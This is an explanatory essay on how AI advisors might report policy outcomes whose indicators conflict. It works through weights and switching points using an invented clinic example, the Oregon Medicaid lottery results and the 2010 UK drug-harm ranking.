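# How AI advisors should report outcomes when indicators move in opposite directions

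## Mixed results and three ways to report them

Governments judge their policies by indicators such as employment, cost and waiting time, which often move in opposite directions. Suppose a region's clinics began opening in the evening a year ago. Since then, the average wait for an appointment has fallen by six days and the average cost of a visit has risen by £3. Assume the evening opening caused both changes. A regional health official asks an AI system whether the policy worked. The system is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and generates answers, summaries and advice. It can produce a fluent yes, a fluent no or a page of qualifications with equal ease.

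Medical researchers, school inspectors and central bankers have long had to report mixed results, and not all in the same way. The official using the AI system has an extra difficulty, because a short answer gives little sign of what went into it or how much each part counted.

### Three situations that look alike

A result is mixed when at least one indicator improves and at least one worsens. The evening clinics had a mixed result, and people who accept both figures can still disagree about whether to keep the new hours.

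Researchers also say "mixed results" when studies disagree about a single indicator, which is better called evidence conflict. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) reports that non-experimental studies of American welfare reform disagreed about its effect on income. If one study of the clinics found shorter waits and another found longer ones, the official would want to compare the samples and methods, and perhaps pay for a better study. Those steps would not help the official weigh the six days against the £3.

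An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups, which was the main concern of Bitler and colleagues. They used a Connecticut experiment that randomly assigned 4,803 welfare cases, about half to a new programme, Jobs First, and the rest to the old rules. Under Jobs First, a woman kept her whole benefit while she earned less than the poverty line, but the benefit normally stopped after 21 months. Over four years, earnings averaged $1,561 a quarter under the old rules and $97 more under Jobs First, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

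Comparing the two groups at each point of the earnings distribution gave a different result. Jobs First changed nothing at the bottom, raised earnings in the middle, and lowered them at the top until the time limit took effect. Economic theory predicts roughly this pattern, because a woman without a job could now take one and lose no benefit, while a woman who earned slightly too much to qualify could cut her hours and collect the benefit too. The method compares distributions, so it does not follow particular women. Averages for the usual subgroups would not have revealed the pattern, because effects varied far more within those subgroups than the averages varied between them.

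More studies help with evidence conflict, and a finer breakdown helps with a misleading average. A mixed result survives both.

### Dominance

One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one, so choosing between them requires no weighing. If the wait had fallen by six days and the cost had not changed, evening opening would have dominated the old hours, and a plain yes would have been correct on those two indicators. In a mixed result, each option is better than the other on at least one indicator, so neither dominates and the test can't decide between them. *Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for British government departments, describes dominance as rare in practice and useful mainly for ruling out inferior options.

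Apparent dominance also depends on which indicators are included. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) is British civil service guidance on methods for comparing options on several criteria, usually with explicit scores and weights. Its worked example compares six possible plans for a fictional crisis-response centre. Other plans dominate two of the six, but the guide warns against dropping either because the comparison doesn't yet include cost. An AI system that found the clinics' waiting times but missed their accounts would make the same mistake if it reported an unqualified success.

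Researchers can make use of cases where no option dominates. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses clinical test cases in which every decision serves some of four principles and works against others. A model's choices then show which principles it prioritizes.

### What the official might read

A verdict combines the indicators into one overall judgement or recommendation. Separate presentation gives only the individual indicators, each with its size and uncertainty. Abstention means declining to give an overall judgement, with or without giving a reason. A conditional verdict is a verdict that includes the weights or priorities under which it holds.

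| Form | Sample answer about the evening clinics |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Evening opening worked, and the region should keep it." |
| Separate presentation | "The average wait fell by six days (plausible range four to eight), and the average cost of a visit rose by £3, according to the clinics' accounts." |
| Abstention | "Whether evening opening worked overall depends on what a shorter wait is worth to the region, so I will not give an overall judgement." |
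| Conditional verdict | "Evening opening worked if the region values each day off the wait at more than 50p a visit; if it values a day at less than that, it did not." |

Separate presentation suits a large and varied readership. Dodgson and colleagues observe that consumer magazines print tables of products because their thousands of readers have different priorities. But readers misuse such tables, often without noticing, by adding up the entries as if every criterion mattered equally or by rejecting an option because of one bad figure. The manual therefore advises government analysts not to put scores from 0 to 100 in a table without weights, because people are likely to add them up. An AI system that gave the clinics "80 for access, 40 for cost" could lead readers to do the same.

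The usefulness of an abstention depends on the reason the advisor gives for it. A refusal without a reason tells the official nothing new. In the sample above, the advisor at least identifies what is missing, but the official still has to work out the answer.

The conditional verdict states how the overall result depends on the reader's priorities, without choosing among them. In the 2003 working-paper version of *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes asked whether Connecticut's Jobs First programme did better overall than the old welfare rules. Their answer depended on how strongly one dislikes inequality, how one values earnings relative to transfers, and whether one counts the programme's greater cost. A legislator who knows where she stands on those three matters can use that answer, though it is less quotable than "welfare reform worked".

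Conditions are worth stating only where the indicators really compete. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026), a paper on AI models whose users can set the balance between objectives, found that correctness and helpfulness reinforced each other in its data. A dial between them would therefore offer users a trade-off that wasn't there.

### Weights and the switching point

Any verdict on a mixed result needs a weight that sets how much a given change in one indicator counts against a given change in another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) describes such trade-offs as the gain on one objective that would compensate for a shortfall on another.

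To calculate with weights, an analyst first puts the indicators on scales. Let ten days of waiting count as 1, and let £10 a visit also count as 1. The clinics then show a scaled gain of 0.6 and a scaled loss of 0.3. Give the gain a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and give the loss what remains, 1 − *w*. The overall score is

0.6*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.9*w* − 0.3

and it is above zero when *w* is above one third. That value is the switching point, the weight at which the verdict changes from one option to the other. With equal weights the score is +0.15 and evening opening comes out ahead. With a weight of one quarter on the gain, the score is −0.075 and the old hours win. For any gain *g* and loss *l* the switching point is *l*/(*g* + *l*), so an advisor can work it out without knowing anybody's weight.

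If the cost scale is changed so that £5 a visit counts as 1, the scaled loss becomes 0.6 and the switching point moves from one third to one half, even though the clinics and the £3 are unchanged. For an official who gives waiting a weight of 0.4, the score is 0.24 − 0.18 = +0.06 on the old scale and 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12 on the new one, so the same weight now produces the opposite verdict.

However, a weight of 0.4 makes each day off the wait worth about 67p a visit on the old scale and about 33p on the new one. Evening opening costs 50p for each day it saves (£3 divided by six) on either scale. A switching point in pounds per day is therefore much harder to misread than one given as a weight, so the sample conditional verdict uses pounds per day.

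Decision theory requires people to give an attribute more weight when the gap between its best and worst outcomes is larger, but they tend not to adjust enough. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) found that the size of the gap made no difference when he asked people directly how important each attribute was. Another set of experiments, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found some adjustment, but less than the theory requires. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of safety, which people weight heavily because it sounds important, even when the options barely differ on it. An AI system should therefore ask the official what the region would give up for a six-day difference in waiting time. If it asks only "how important is waiting time to you?", the answer may not reflect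 the size of that difference and should not be fed into a formula.

### Doubt about facts and disagreement about values

The fall in waiting time is an estimate, with a plausible range of four to eight days. The £3 works out at about 38p per day if the fall is eight days and 75p if it is four. Anywhere in that range, a region that values a day at £1 should keep the evening hours, and one that values it at 20p should drop them. The uncertainty affects the decision only if a region values a day at between 38p and 75p. Another year of records might narrow the estimate to between five and a half and six and a half days, and the decision would then be uncertain only for values between roughly 46p and 55p.

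Clinic records, however many there are, cannot resolve the difference between the £1 region and the 20p region. A survey could establish what patients say they would pay for a shorter wait, and cost-benefit analysts commission such surveys. But it would not settle whether patients' valuation should count for more than that of the taxpayers who pay the bill.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two kinds of question in an experiment. They gave language models written medical cases and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. By comparing the answers, they inferred how many times more weight the model's recommendations in effect gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral. The calculation has the same form as the one for the switching point. If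 a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the right rule is to refer whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Two doctors can therefore both be right that a patient has a 30% chance of needing emergency care and still give opposite advice, because they weigh the two errors differently.

The models were good at the factual part, ranking patients by urgency almost perfectly on the main set of cases, with scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on a measure where 1 is perfect. However, their implied cost ratios varied from model to model, and within one model depending on how much it reasoned before answering. Nobody had chosen these ratios, and a clinician could not easily have guessed them.

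The team then told GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by about half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. If the instruction had only changed how the model weighed the two errors, unnecessary referrals should have risen somewhat, so part of the earlier failure was probably inconsistency. The Claude models also moved in the right direction, but less far than the instructions asked.

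Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for priorities before it advises, or else use a safety-first default and state it openly. Their cases concern single patients, not policies, but an official who gets a bare "yes" about the clinics is probably in a similar position. The answer depends on how much the model values a day's wait, and another model might have valued it differently.

### When neither option is better

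So far every weight has produced an answer: ahead, behind or, exactly at the switching point, level. Some philosophers think this picture leaves something out. Two options can stand in a relation of incomparability, in which neither is better and they are not equally good. (Many philosophers call this relation incommensurability, and some keep "incomparable" for a stricter idea.)

The case for it is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, with neither seeming better. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it the better choice. To many people it clearly does not. If they are right, the two careers were not equally good.

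The test works on the clinics too. Suppose the official has thought hard about the evening hours and finds neither arrangement better, and the extra cost then falls by 10p. If the official now decides to keep the evening hours, the two arrangements were about equally good. If the official is no nearer a decision, a report that the policy "broke even" would be false.

Philosophers dispute what the argument proves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out several replies. One is that a ranking exists but people don't know it. Another is that the word "better" is vague, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects on these grounds that the test cannot tell incomparability from vagueness. Ruth Chang accepts the test but holds that the options can be compared because they stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". An advisor need not settle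 the dispute, because on all of these views someone whose judgement fails the test has no good ground for declaring a tie.

A single weighted sum cannot represent the official's state of mind, because it always rates one outcome as better than, worse than or equal to another. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) raises this objection to AI agents that work by optimisation. Listing the undominated options does not help either, since the list cannot distinguish a hard choice from a tie, or even from an easy choice between averting a catastrophe and getting a slice of cake. Wang proposes running several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as settled only when they all agree. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has built it yet.

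Suppose that any value between 40p and £1 for a day off the wait is reasonable. Evening opening costs 50p for each day it takes off the wait, so some reasonable valuations favour it, others don't, and the choice is hard. If the extra cost falls from £3 to £2.70, the price is 45p a day and the choice is still hard, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. If it falls to £2.10, the price is 35p a day, and an unconditional verdict is justified because every reasonable valuation favours evening opening. Wang insists that the range from 40p to £1 differs from the margin of error on the waiting times, because it contains no true value for further research to find.

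LLM advisors don't fit this account neatly. Wang grants that they can call a choice hard, and that the argument about optimisers may not apply to them directly. But it is unclear whether the choices they call hard are the ones that are hard. Records of what people chose do not show whether they preferred the option or just picked one, and this weakens any model that learns from human preferences.

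Telling the official that either arrangement is defensible also carries a risk. The region might keep the evening hours this year, switch next year to daytime hours with slightly worse staffing, and return the year after to evening hours at £3.20 a visit. Each step could be defensible, because making one option slightly worse does not settle a hard choice, but the region would end up with a worse version of what it started with. Philosophers usually reply that making a choice gives some reason to stick to it. An AI system with no record of the last decision cannot take that reason into account.

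## The Oregon Medicaid lottery: one set of results, opposite verdicts

The cause of both changes was given in the example of the invented clinics, but researchers studying a real policy first have to show that it had any effect. They got an unusually good chance to do this in 2008, when Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The results were mixed, and in May 2013 commentators drew opposite conclusions from the same paper.

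### How a lottery measures a policy

The places were in a part of Medicaid for poor adults who did not qualify on other grounds, such as disability. Oregon had closed it to new enrollees in 2004 for lack of money, but by 2008 the state could afford to cover about 10,000 more people. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) report in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that 89,824 people signed up in five weeks and the state drew 35,169 names. Winners gained only the right to apply. About 60% of them applied, and the state rejected roughly half of those, mostly because their incomes were too high, so about 30% of the winners enrolled.

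People who get insurance usually differ from people who don't in health, income and other ways, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. In Oregon, a lottery decided who could apply for Medicaid, so comparing all the winners with all the losers gives the effect of being allowed to apply.

Estimating the effect of the insurance itself takes one more step. Among the people whom the researchers later interviewed, winning the lottery raised the chance of having Medicaid by 24.1 percentage points. If winning affected people only by getting some of them insured, the average effect on those who gained insurance by winning is about four times the difference between winners and losers. The published fall of 9.15 points in depression therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points between winners and losers. The same calculation makes the margin of error about four times as wide.

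The assumption that winning affected people only through insurance is not quite true, because caseworkers who took applications in person also offered help with food stamps. The estimates also apply only to people who got insured because they won, not to everyone a larger expansion would reach.

### What Medicaid changed

*The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews, blood pressure readings and blood tests from 12,229 people around Portland about two years after the lottery. The researchers had filed plans for nearly all of their analyses in advance, which limits the room to pick flattering results. *Medicaid Increases Emergency Department Use* (Taubman, Allen and colleagues, 2014) uses records from twelve hospitals to count emergency visits. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the effect could be,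 given the data.

| Outcome | Without Medicaid | Change with Medicaid | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive screen for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 points (−16.7 to −1.6) | Improved |
| Catastrophic medical spending (over 30% of income) | 5.5% | −4.5 points (−8.3 to −0.7) | Improved |
| Any medical debt | 56.8% | −13.3 points (−21.6 to −5.0) | Improved |
| Borrowed money or skipped payments because of medical bills | 24.4% | −14.2 points (−21.0 to −7.4) | Improved |
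| Elevated blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 points (−7.2 to +4.5) | Too imprecise |
| High cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 points (−7.8 to +2.9) | Too imprecise |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 points (−4.4 to +2.6) | Too imprecise |
| Visits to a doctor's office, per year | 5.5 | +2.7 (+0.9 to +4.5) | Improved, as access |
| Medical spending, per year | $3,257 | +$1,172 (+$199 to +$2,144) | Worsened, as cost |
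| Emergency visits in 12 months, from interviews | 1.0 | +0.09 (−0.23 to +0.42) | Too imprecise |
| Emergency visits in 18 months, from hospital records | 1.02 | +0.41 (+0.17 to +0.65) | Worsened, as cost |

(Taubman and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for the last row, and the interval follows from it.)

Some of these labels are open to argument. The extra office visits count as an improvement in access, but they are also part of the extra $1,172 in spending. The rise in emergency department visits looks like a failure because politicians had often promised that Medicaid would reduce them. The increase came entirely from visits that did not end in a hospital admission, and much of it from complaints that a family doctor could have treated. But a patient with an ear infection on a Saturday night may think such a visit is what insurance is for. An AI system that coloured the rows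 green and red would be taking a side on some of these questions.

### What "not significant" means

By the usual standard, an effect is statistically insignificant when its 95% interval includes zero, but the true effect may not be zero. The interval for high blood pressure includes both a fall of 7.2 percentage points, which would remove more than 40% of the cases, and a rise of 4.5 points, which would add more than a quarter, and doctors would care about either change.

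The blood sugar result shows how little the study could detect. Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes medication by 5.4 percentage points. Earlier trials suggest that these drugs lower glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, by about one percentage point in people who take them, so the expected fall across the whole group is about 0.05 points. The confidence interval for the average ran from −0.09 to +0.11. Even if the drugs worked as well in Oregon as in the trials, the study would probably have found "no significant effect".

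The data do exclude some large benefits, though. Baicker and colleagues combined blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors into a predicted ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They could rule out a fall of more than 20% in that risk, so Medicaid did not transform cardiovascular health within two years.

Better data can reveal an effect that an earlier, insignificant result missed, as happened with emergency visits. In interviews, people reported a change of +0.09 visits a year, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial rise. Hospital records, which covered about 25,000 people over a longer period and did not depend on memory, showed a rise of 40%, or roughly 0.27 visits a year. That figure was within the interval from the interviews. A reader who had taken the interviews to mean "no effect on emergency visits" would have had to retract that conclusion eight months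 later.

### The verdicts of May 2013

KFF Health News noted that the Associated Press ran the headline "Depression rates for uninsured dropped with Medicaid coverage", while Bloomberg's was "Medicaid coverage may not improve the health of poor in U.S." Both are defensible, and each covers a different part of the table. Other writers went further, and Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer (2019) collected some of their contrasting verdicts in *The Value of Medicaid*, including "Spending on Medicaid Doesn't Actually Help the Poor" from a *Washington Post* blog and "Medicaid Works" from the Oregon Center for Public Policy.

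Part of the disagreement came from a plain error, which was to report "no significant improvement" as "no effect". The Daily Beast's *Study*, published the day the results came out, said that the trial showed "no impact on objective measures of health" and, two sentences later, that there was "no significant improvement". Only the second statement is true. The mistake was not confined to Medicaid's critics. NBER's *The Value of Medicaid*, a bulletin from the research bureau that hosts the experiment's data, also reported "no effect on mortality or physical health". One critic, the economist Casey Mulligan, described the results correctly. He strongly opposed the 2010 health law that was about to expand Medicaid, but he pointed out that several health measures had improved by amounts too small to pass the usual significance test but not necessarily unimportant. CEPR (2013), from a think tank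 on the other side of the argument, praised him for this.

Correcting the error would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what Medicaid is for, and more blood samples would not have settled that. The columnist Jennifer Rubin, whom the Cato Institute quoted with approval, compared Medicaid to a heart drug that had done badly in a large trial and said that nobody would then market such a drug. The comparison works if the purpose of insurance is to lower blood pressure. Baicker and colleagues describe insurance as a financial product that protects people from ruinous bills. By that standard Medicaid did very well, cutting catastrophic spending by more than 80%. Krugman (2013), in *Medicaid Nonsense*, likewise put the fall in financial distress and depression first.

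People also disagreed about the burden of proof. Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw "zero evidence" of better physical health. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *ObamaCare's Medicaid Expansion* (2013) reports that he also saw a huge "STOP" sign for the coming expansion. "Zero" is too strong, because the estimates for elevated blood pressure, high cholesterol and high blood sugar all leaned slightly towards improvement. But somebody who thinks it worse to waste public money than to withhold useful coverage can reasonably ask for firmer proof than the study gave. The doctor weighing a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral makes the same kind of judgement.

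In *Oregon and Medicaid and evidence and chill people*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, Aaron Carroll and Austin Frakt quoted the findings at length and called them "mixed". That was accurate, but it didn't help a governor decide whether to expand the programme.

### An attempt at one number

Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer tried to supply what the headlines lacked. They asked how much ordinary spending a recipient could give up and still be as well off as without Medicaid. That amount, γ, solves

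E[u(c₀, h₀)] = E[u(c₁ − γ, h₁)]

where *u* is a person's wellbeing, *c* is spending on everything except medical care, *h* is health, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for life without and with Medicaid. E is the average over the good and bad luck a person might have.

The costs come from the experiment's first-year survey. Medicaid spent about $3,600 a year on each recipient. Without it, the same people would have used $2,721 of care and paid $569 of that themselves, while hospitals and other third parties would have covered the remaining $2,152. About 60% of Medicaid's spending therefore replaced what these third parties would have paid, leaving a net cost of $1,448 per recipient.

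The economists estimated Medicaid's value to recipients in two ways. First, they wrote a formula for how people value spending and health and put the measured changes into it, which gave $1,675 a year. Second, they assumed that people already choose their medical care sensibly, so they didn't need to put a price on health. Medicaid then works like a price cut, from the 21 cents in the dollar that uninsured people were paying to nothing. The cut is worth $661 on average, plus the value of the security of having money left when illness strikes. They estimated that security at $760 when they inferred people's other spending from their medical bills, and at $133 when they took it from a national survey.

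| Method | Value to a recipient, per year | Per dollar of public spending | Per dollar of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for spending and health | $1,675 | $0.47 | $1.16 |
| Price cut, other spending inferred from bills | $1,421 | $0.39 | $0.98 |
| Price cut, other spending from a national survey | $793 | $0.22 | $0.55 |

The choice of denominator matters at least as much as the choice of method. The 2015 working paper by Finkelstein, Hendren and Luttmer opened with a value for Medicaid of about $0.2 to $0.4 per dollar of government spending, while the published abstract opens with $0.5 to $1.2 per dollar of net cost. Someone who read only those summaries could easily think that Medicaid had become about three times as valuable for the money.

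The result also depends on other assumptions. If people dislike risk more than the economists assumed (a coefficient of 5 instead of 3), the first method gives $2.8 per dollar of net cost instead of $1.2. If patients don't share their medical bills with their families, the second row of the table rises from $1.0 to $2.2. The first method also values a year in full health at $5,000, compared with a conventional $100,000 for Americans in general, because poor people have little other spending to give up.

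The first method uses people's own ratings of their health. Blood pressure, which dominated the argument in 2013, doesn't enter the main estimates. In the first-year study, about two thirds of the improvement in self-rated health had appeared soon after the draw, before the winners were using more care. Some of the improvement was probably relief at having won.

Finally, the estimate measures Medicaid's value to recipients in their own dollars, but society may care more about a dollar for a poor person than about a dollar for an average one. Recipients' spending is about 40% of the typical level. Under one common assumption about how the value of money falls as people get richer, a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much to them as to a typical person, and under the assumption the economists used elsewhere in the paper, nearly 20 times as much. Either multiplier changes the result far more than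 the choice among the three rows does.

### Later findings

Giannouchos, Ukert and Andrews (2022), in *Association of Medicaid Expansion With Emergency Department Visits by Medical Urgency*, studied 80.6 million emergency visits in four states and found that visits fell in the states that expanded Medicaid, relative to those that did not. This is evidence conflict, because the Oregon study found that visits rose. Oregon has the stronger design because it used a lottery, while states chose whether to expand. But the lottery insured too few people to change how Oregon's clinics and hospitals worked, which a statewide expansion might do.

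*The High-benefit Approach*, a 2025 paper on choosing whom to treat, describes a reanalysis that used machine learning to look for people whose blood pressure improved more than average. The reanalysis found a group that did improve, which the overall figure had hidden because other people did not benefit. Baicker and colleagues had found no significant change in the older and sicker groups they chose in advance, so the finding needs testing on new data before a state relies on it.

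### Four ways to write it up

Suppose a legislator considering a similar expansion asks an AI system whether Oregon's worked. The system could answer, "Yes. Medicaid reduced depression and protected poor adults from ruinous medical bills." It could also answer, "No. Medicaid raised medical spending by about a third and did not measurably improve physical health." The findings cited in both answers are true, but each answer leaves out half the results in the table and the weights that would justify ignoring them.

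A separate presentation might read: "Medicaid cut the share of people screening positive for depression by 9 percentage points (2 to 17) and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. It raised medical spending by about $1,170 a person each year ($200 to $2,140) and emergency visits by about 40%. The study was too small to show whether blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar changed. The change in the share with elevated blood pressure could have been anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise." The Oregon Health Study Group's *About the Study* reports employment this way, stating that the data rule out a fall of more than 4.4 points or a rise of more than 1.2. Reporting the findings separately does not show how to weigh them against each other.

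An advisor could abstain by saying only, "Whether the expansion was worthwhile depends on what financial security for poor adults is worth to your state, so I will not give an overall judgement." This omits everything the experiment found. It may also lead the legislator to think the evidence is weak, when randomised evidence on a social programme is rarely this good.

An advisor can use the welfare estimates to give a conditional verdict: "If your state values a dollar's benefit to a poor adult at more than about $2.10 to $4.50 of public money, depending on the method, the expansion was worth its full cost. If you also count each dollar that hospitals and others saved as a dollar gained, the threshold falls to between about $0.90 and $1.80." These thresholds, called switching points, are the full or net cost divided by the value to recipients. They depend on every assumption behind that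 value, including the ones about risk and families, and few legislators will have a figure for how much public money they think a dollar's benefit to a poor adult is worth.

They also compare Medicaid only with doing nothing. Recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a cash supplement for low earners, value it at about $0.9 per dollar of public spending. Medicaid's comparable figure depends on who ended up with the $2,152 in savings, which nobody yet knows. It is $0.5 to $1.2 if the government was already covering the unpaid bills, and $0.5 to $0.8 if the savings went to hospital owners or other well-off people.

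## The 2010 ranking of drug harms: building a verdict from weights

In June 2010 a panel of British drug experts gave a weight to each kind of harm that drugs cause, added up the weighted scores, and concluded that alcohol was more harmful than heroin or crack cocaine. By contrast, the commentators who argued about the Oregon results seldom said how much a fall in depression should count against a rise in public spending.

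David Nutt, a professor of neuropsychopharmacology, led the panel. The Home Secretary had sacked him as a government adviser in late 2009 over his views on the harmfulness of drugs and the evidence behind drug policy, as Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) recounts. Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which supplied most of the panel. His earlier ranking, published in 2007, averaged nine criteria, and critics had objected to both the choice of criteria and the lack of weights. The new study used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), with a separate weight for each criterion.

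### Scoring the drugs

*Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a model with 16 criteria, which the government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had drawn up the year before. Nine measure harm to users, including death by poisoning, death from slower or indirect causes such as lung cancer and road accidents, dependence, and the loss of a job or a marriage. Seven measure harm to other people, including injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost.

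The panel met for one day and scored 20 drugs on every criterion, 320 scores in all. The most harmful drug on a criterion got 100, a drug that did no harm of that kind got 0, and a score of 50 meant half as harmful as the worst drug. A specialist in decision analysis ran the discussion, and members often changed their scores after hearing what others had seen.

Some of these scores can be compared with data. For five drugs, the panel's scores for lethality correlated almost perfectly (0.98 and 0.99) with British death statistics. For 12 drugs, they correlated less closely (0.66) with a published measure of how far a lethal dose exceeds a normal one. No statistics could confirm the weights this way.

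### Swing weighting

The most harmful drug on each criterion scores 100, but a 100 for deaths and a 100 for crime do not necessarily represent equal harm. To make the scores comparable before adding them up, the panel used swing weighting, in which people compare the difference in harm between 0 and 100 on one criterion with the difference between 0 and 100 on another.

Suppose two invented drugs are compared on deaths and burglaries per year. Drug A causes 1,000 deaths and 2,000 burglaries, and Drug B causes 500 deaths and 20,000 burglaries. The swing therefore runs from 0 to 1,000 for deaths and from 0 to 20,000 for burglaries. A panel cares most about the swing on deaths, so it sets that at 100. It thinks the swing on burglaries matters 40% as much, so it sets that at 40. Dividing each number by their total, 140, gives weights of about 0.71 and 0.29.

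| | Score for deaths | Score for burglaries | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 10 | 74 |
| Drug B | 50 | 100 | 64 |

These weights treat one death as equal to 50 burglaries, and a panel that finds this figure absurd can go back and change them.

Now suppose the drugs cause only 100 and 50 deaths, with the burglaries unchanged. The scores stay the same, because Drug A is still the worst on deaths and Drug B is still half as bad. But the swing on deaths is now a tenth of its former size. A panel that still equates one death with 50 burglaries must give deaths a weight of 0.2 and burglaries 0.8, which makes Drug B far more harmful, by 90 to 28. If the panel kept the old weights, reasoning that lives matter more than property, it would now equate one death with 500 burglaries. Fischer's experiments on the size of the gap between outcomes showed that people are prone to this error.

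Nutt's panel was asked how big each difference in harm was and "how much do you care about that difference?" Among the physical harms to users, the members gave indirect deaths the highest weight, 100, and direct poisoning 80. They then compared the heaviest criterion in each group with the heaviest in the others, and scaled all 16 weights to add up to 1. The nine criteria for harm to users received 46% of the total weight, and the seven for harm to others received 54%.

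The overall score of a drug is then the weighted sum

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

where each *s* is the drug's score on one criterion and each *w* is that criterion's weight.

### Why alcohol came first

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |
| Methamphetamine | 32 | 1 | 33 |

(The paper gives most of these figures directly. Alcohol's 26 and methamphetamine's 1 are the overall score minus the other part.)

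Alcohol ranked fourth on harm to users but first overall, because its score for harm to others was more than twice that of any other drug. The verdict therefore depends on the relative weight given to the two kinds of harm.

Analysts test this kind of dependence with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the weights and see whether the order changes. Suppose somebody thinks that harm to users should count *k* times as much as it did for the panel. Crack overtakes alcohol when

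37*k* + 17 > 26*k* + 46

which happens when *k* is above 29/11, or about 2.6. For heroin the switching point is 25/8, or about 3.1. Put as shares of the total weight, harm to users would have to rise from 46% to about 69% for crack to pass alcohol, and to about 73% for heroin. (The published scores are rounded, so these figures are approximate.) Heroin never takes first place this way, because crack passes it once *k* exceeds about 1.3.

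A factor of 2.6 is a wide margin, so anyone whose priorities are close to the panel's will also put alcohol first. Someone who thinks adults should be free to harm themselves will put it first by an even wider margin. But a doctor advising one patient may care almost entirely about harm to the user, and by that measure crack, heroin and methamphetamine are all worse than alcohol.

An AI advisor could report the ranking in two sentences: "The panel judged alcohol the most harmful drug in Britain, mainly because of the harm it does to people other than the drinker. If you give harm to users more than about 2.6 times the weight the panel gave it, crack cocaine comes first." The reader would also need to know that the panel split the weight almost evenly between harm to users and harm to others.

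The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria, which this calculation takes as given. Alcohol was fifth in the 2007 ranking, which used nine equally weighted criteria, and drinking is unlikely to have become so much worse in three years that it explains alcohol's higher rank in 2010. Nutt and colleagues point out that social harms made up nearly half of the British score but only a quarter of the score in a Dutch ranking, which pushes alcohol up and tobacco down in the British one. Adding a criterion to such a model also adds weight to whatever it measures, and the criteria overlap. Crime has its own heading, for example, and its costs appear again under economic cost.

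### The case against a single score

In the best-known critique, *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) accept that science should inform drug policy but think a single ranking is the wrong way to do it.

Part of their argument is that the panel scored the two kinds of harm on different bases. It judged harm to users per person, so a drug's popularity doesn't affect that part of the score, but it judged harm to others mostly for the country as a whole, where popularity matters a great deal. The combined score therefore measures neither the danger of taking a drug nor its total harm to society. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB, a sedative used at parties, scored 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. The panel had rated the two drugs equally harmful to each user, and tobacco's 170 times as many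 users hardly affected the result. This is a serious fault in a ranking meant for national policy, and better weights would not fix it.

Adding up the scores also assumes that each harm matters to the same extent whatever the other harms are, which isn't true of dependence. A substance that people cannot give up but that does them no harm is nothing to worry about, and Caulkins and colleagues compare it to water. A poison that nobody wants to take is not much of a social problem either. The danger comes from dependence and harm together, and a weighted sum doesn't capture that. If dependence had a tenth of the total weight, a harmless but highly addictive substance would score 10, one point more than ecstasy did. MCDA has formulas that allow for such interactions, but they are harder for a panel to fill in and for a reader to follow.

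Caulkins and colleagues say that experts have no special authority on the weights. Giving poisoning 80% of the weight of indirect death is a judgement about how much each matters, and voters might disagree. The panel also left out benefits such as enjoyment, which is largely why alcohol is legal.

Their deepest objection would apply even if the scores were perfect. A government chooses between possible laws for each drug, not between alcohol and heroin, so it needs to know how much harm a change in the law would remove or create. The scores would be the right guide if a government could pick one drug and make its harms vanish. Banning alcohol, which scored 72, would not do that, and it would add the harms of a black market. So someone can accept every score and still oppose prohibition. Decisions about different drugs also affect each other. A government that banned everything scoring above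 30 would ban crack but permit powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack.

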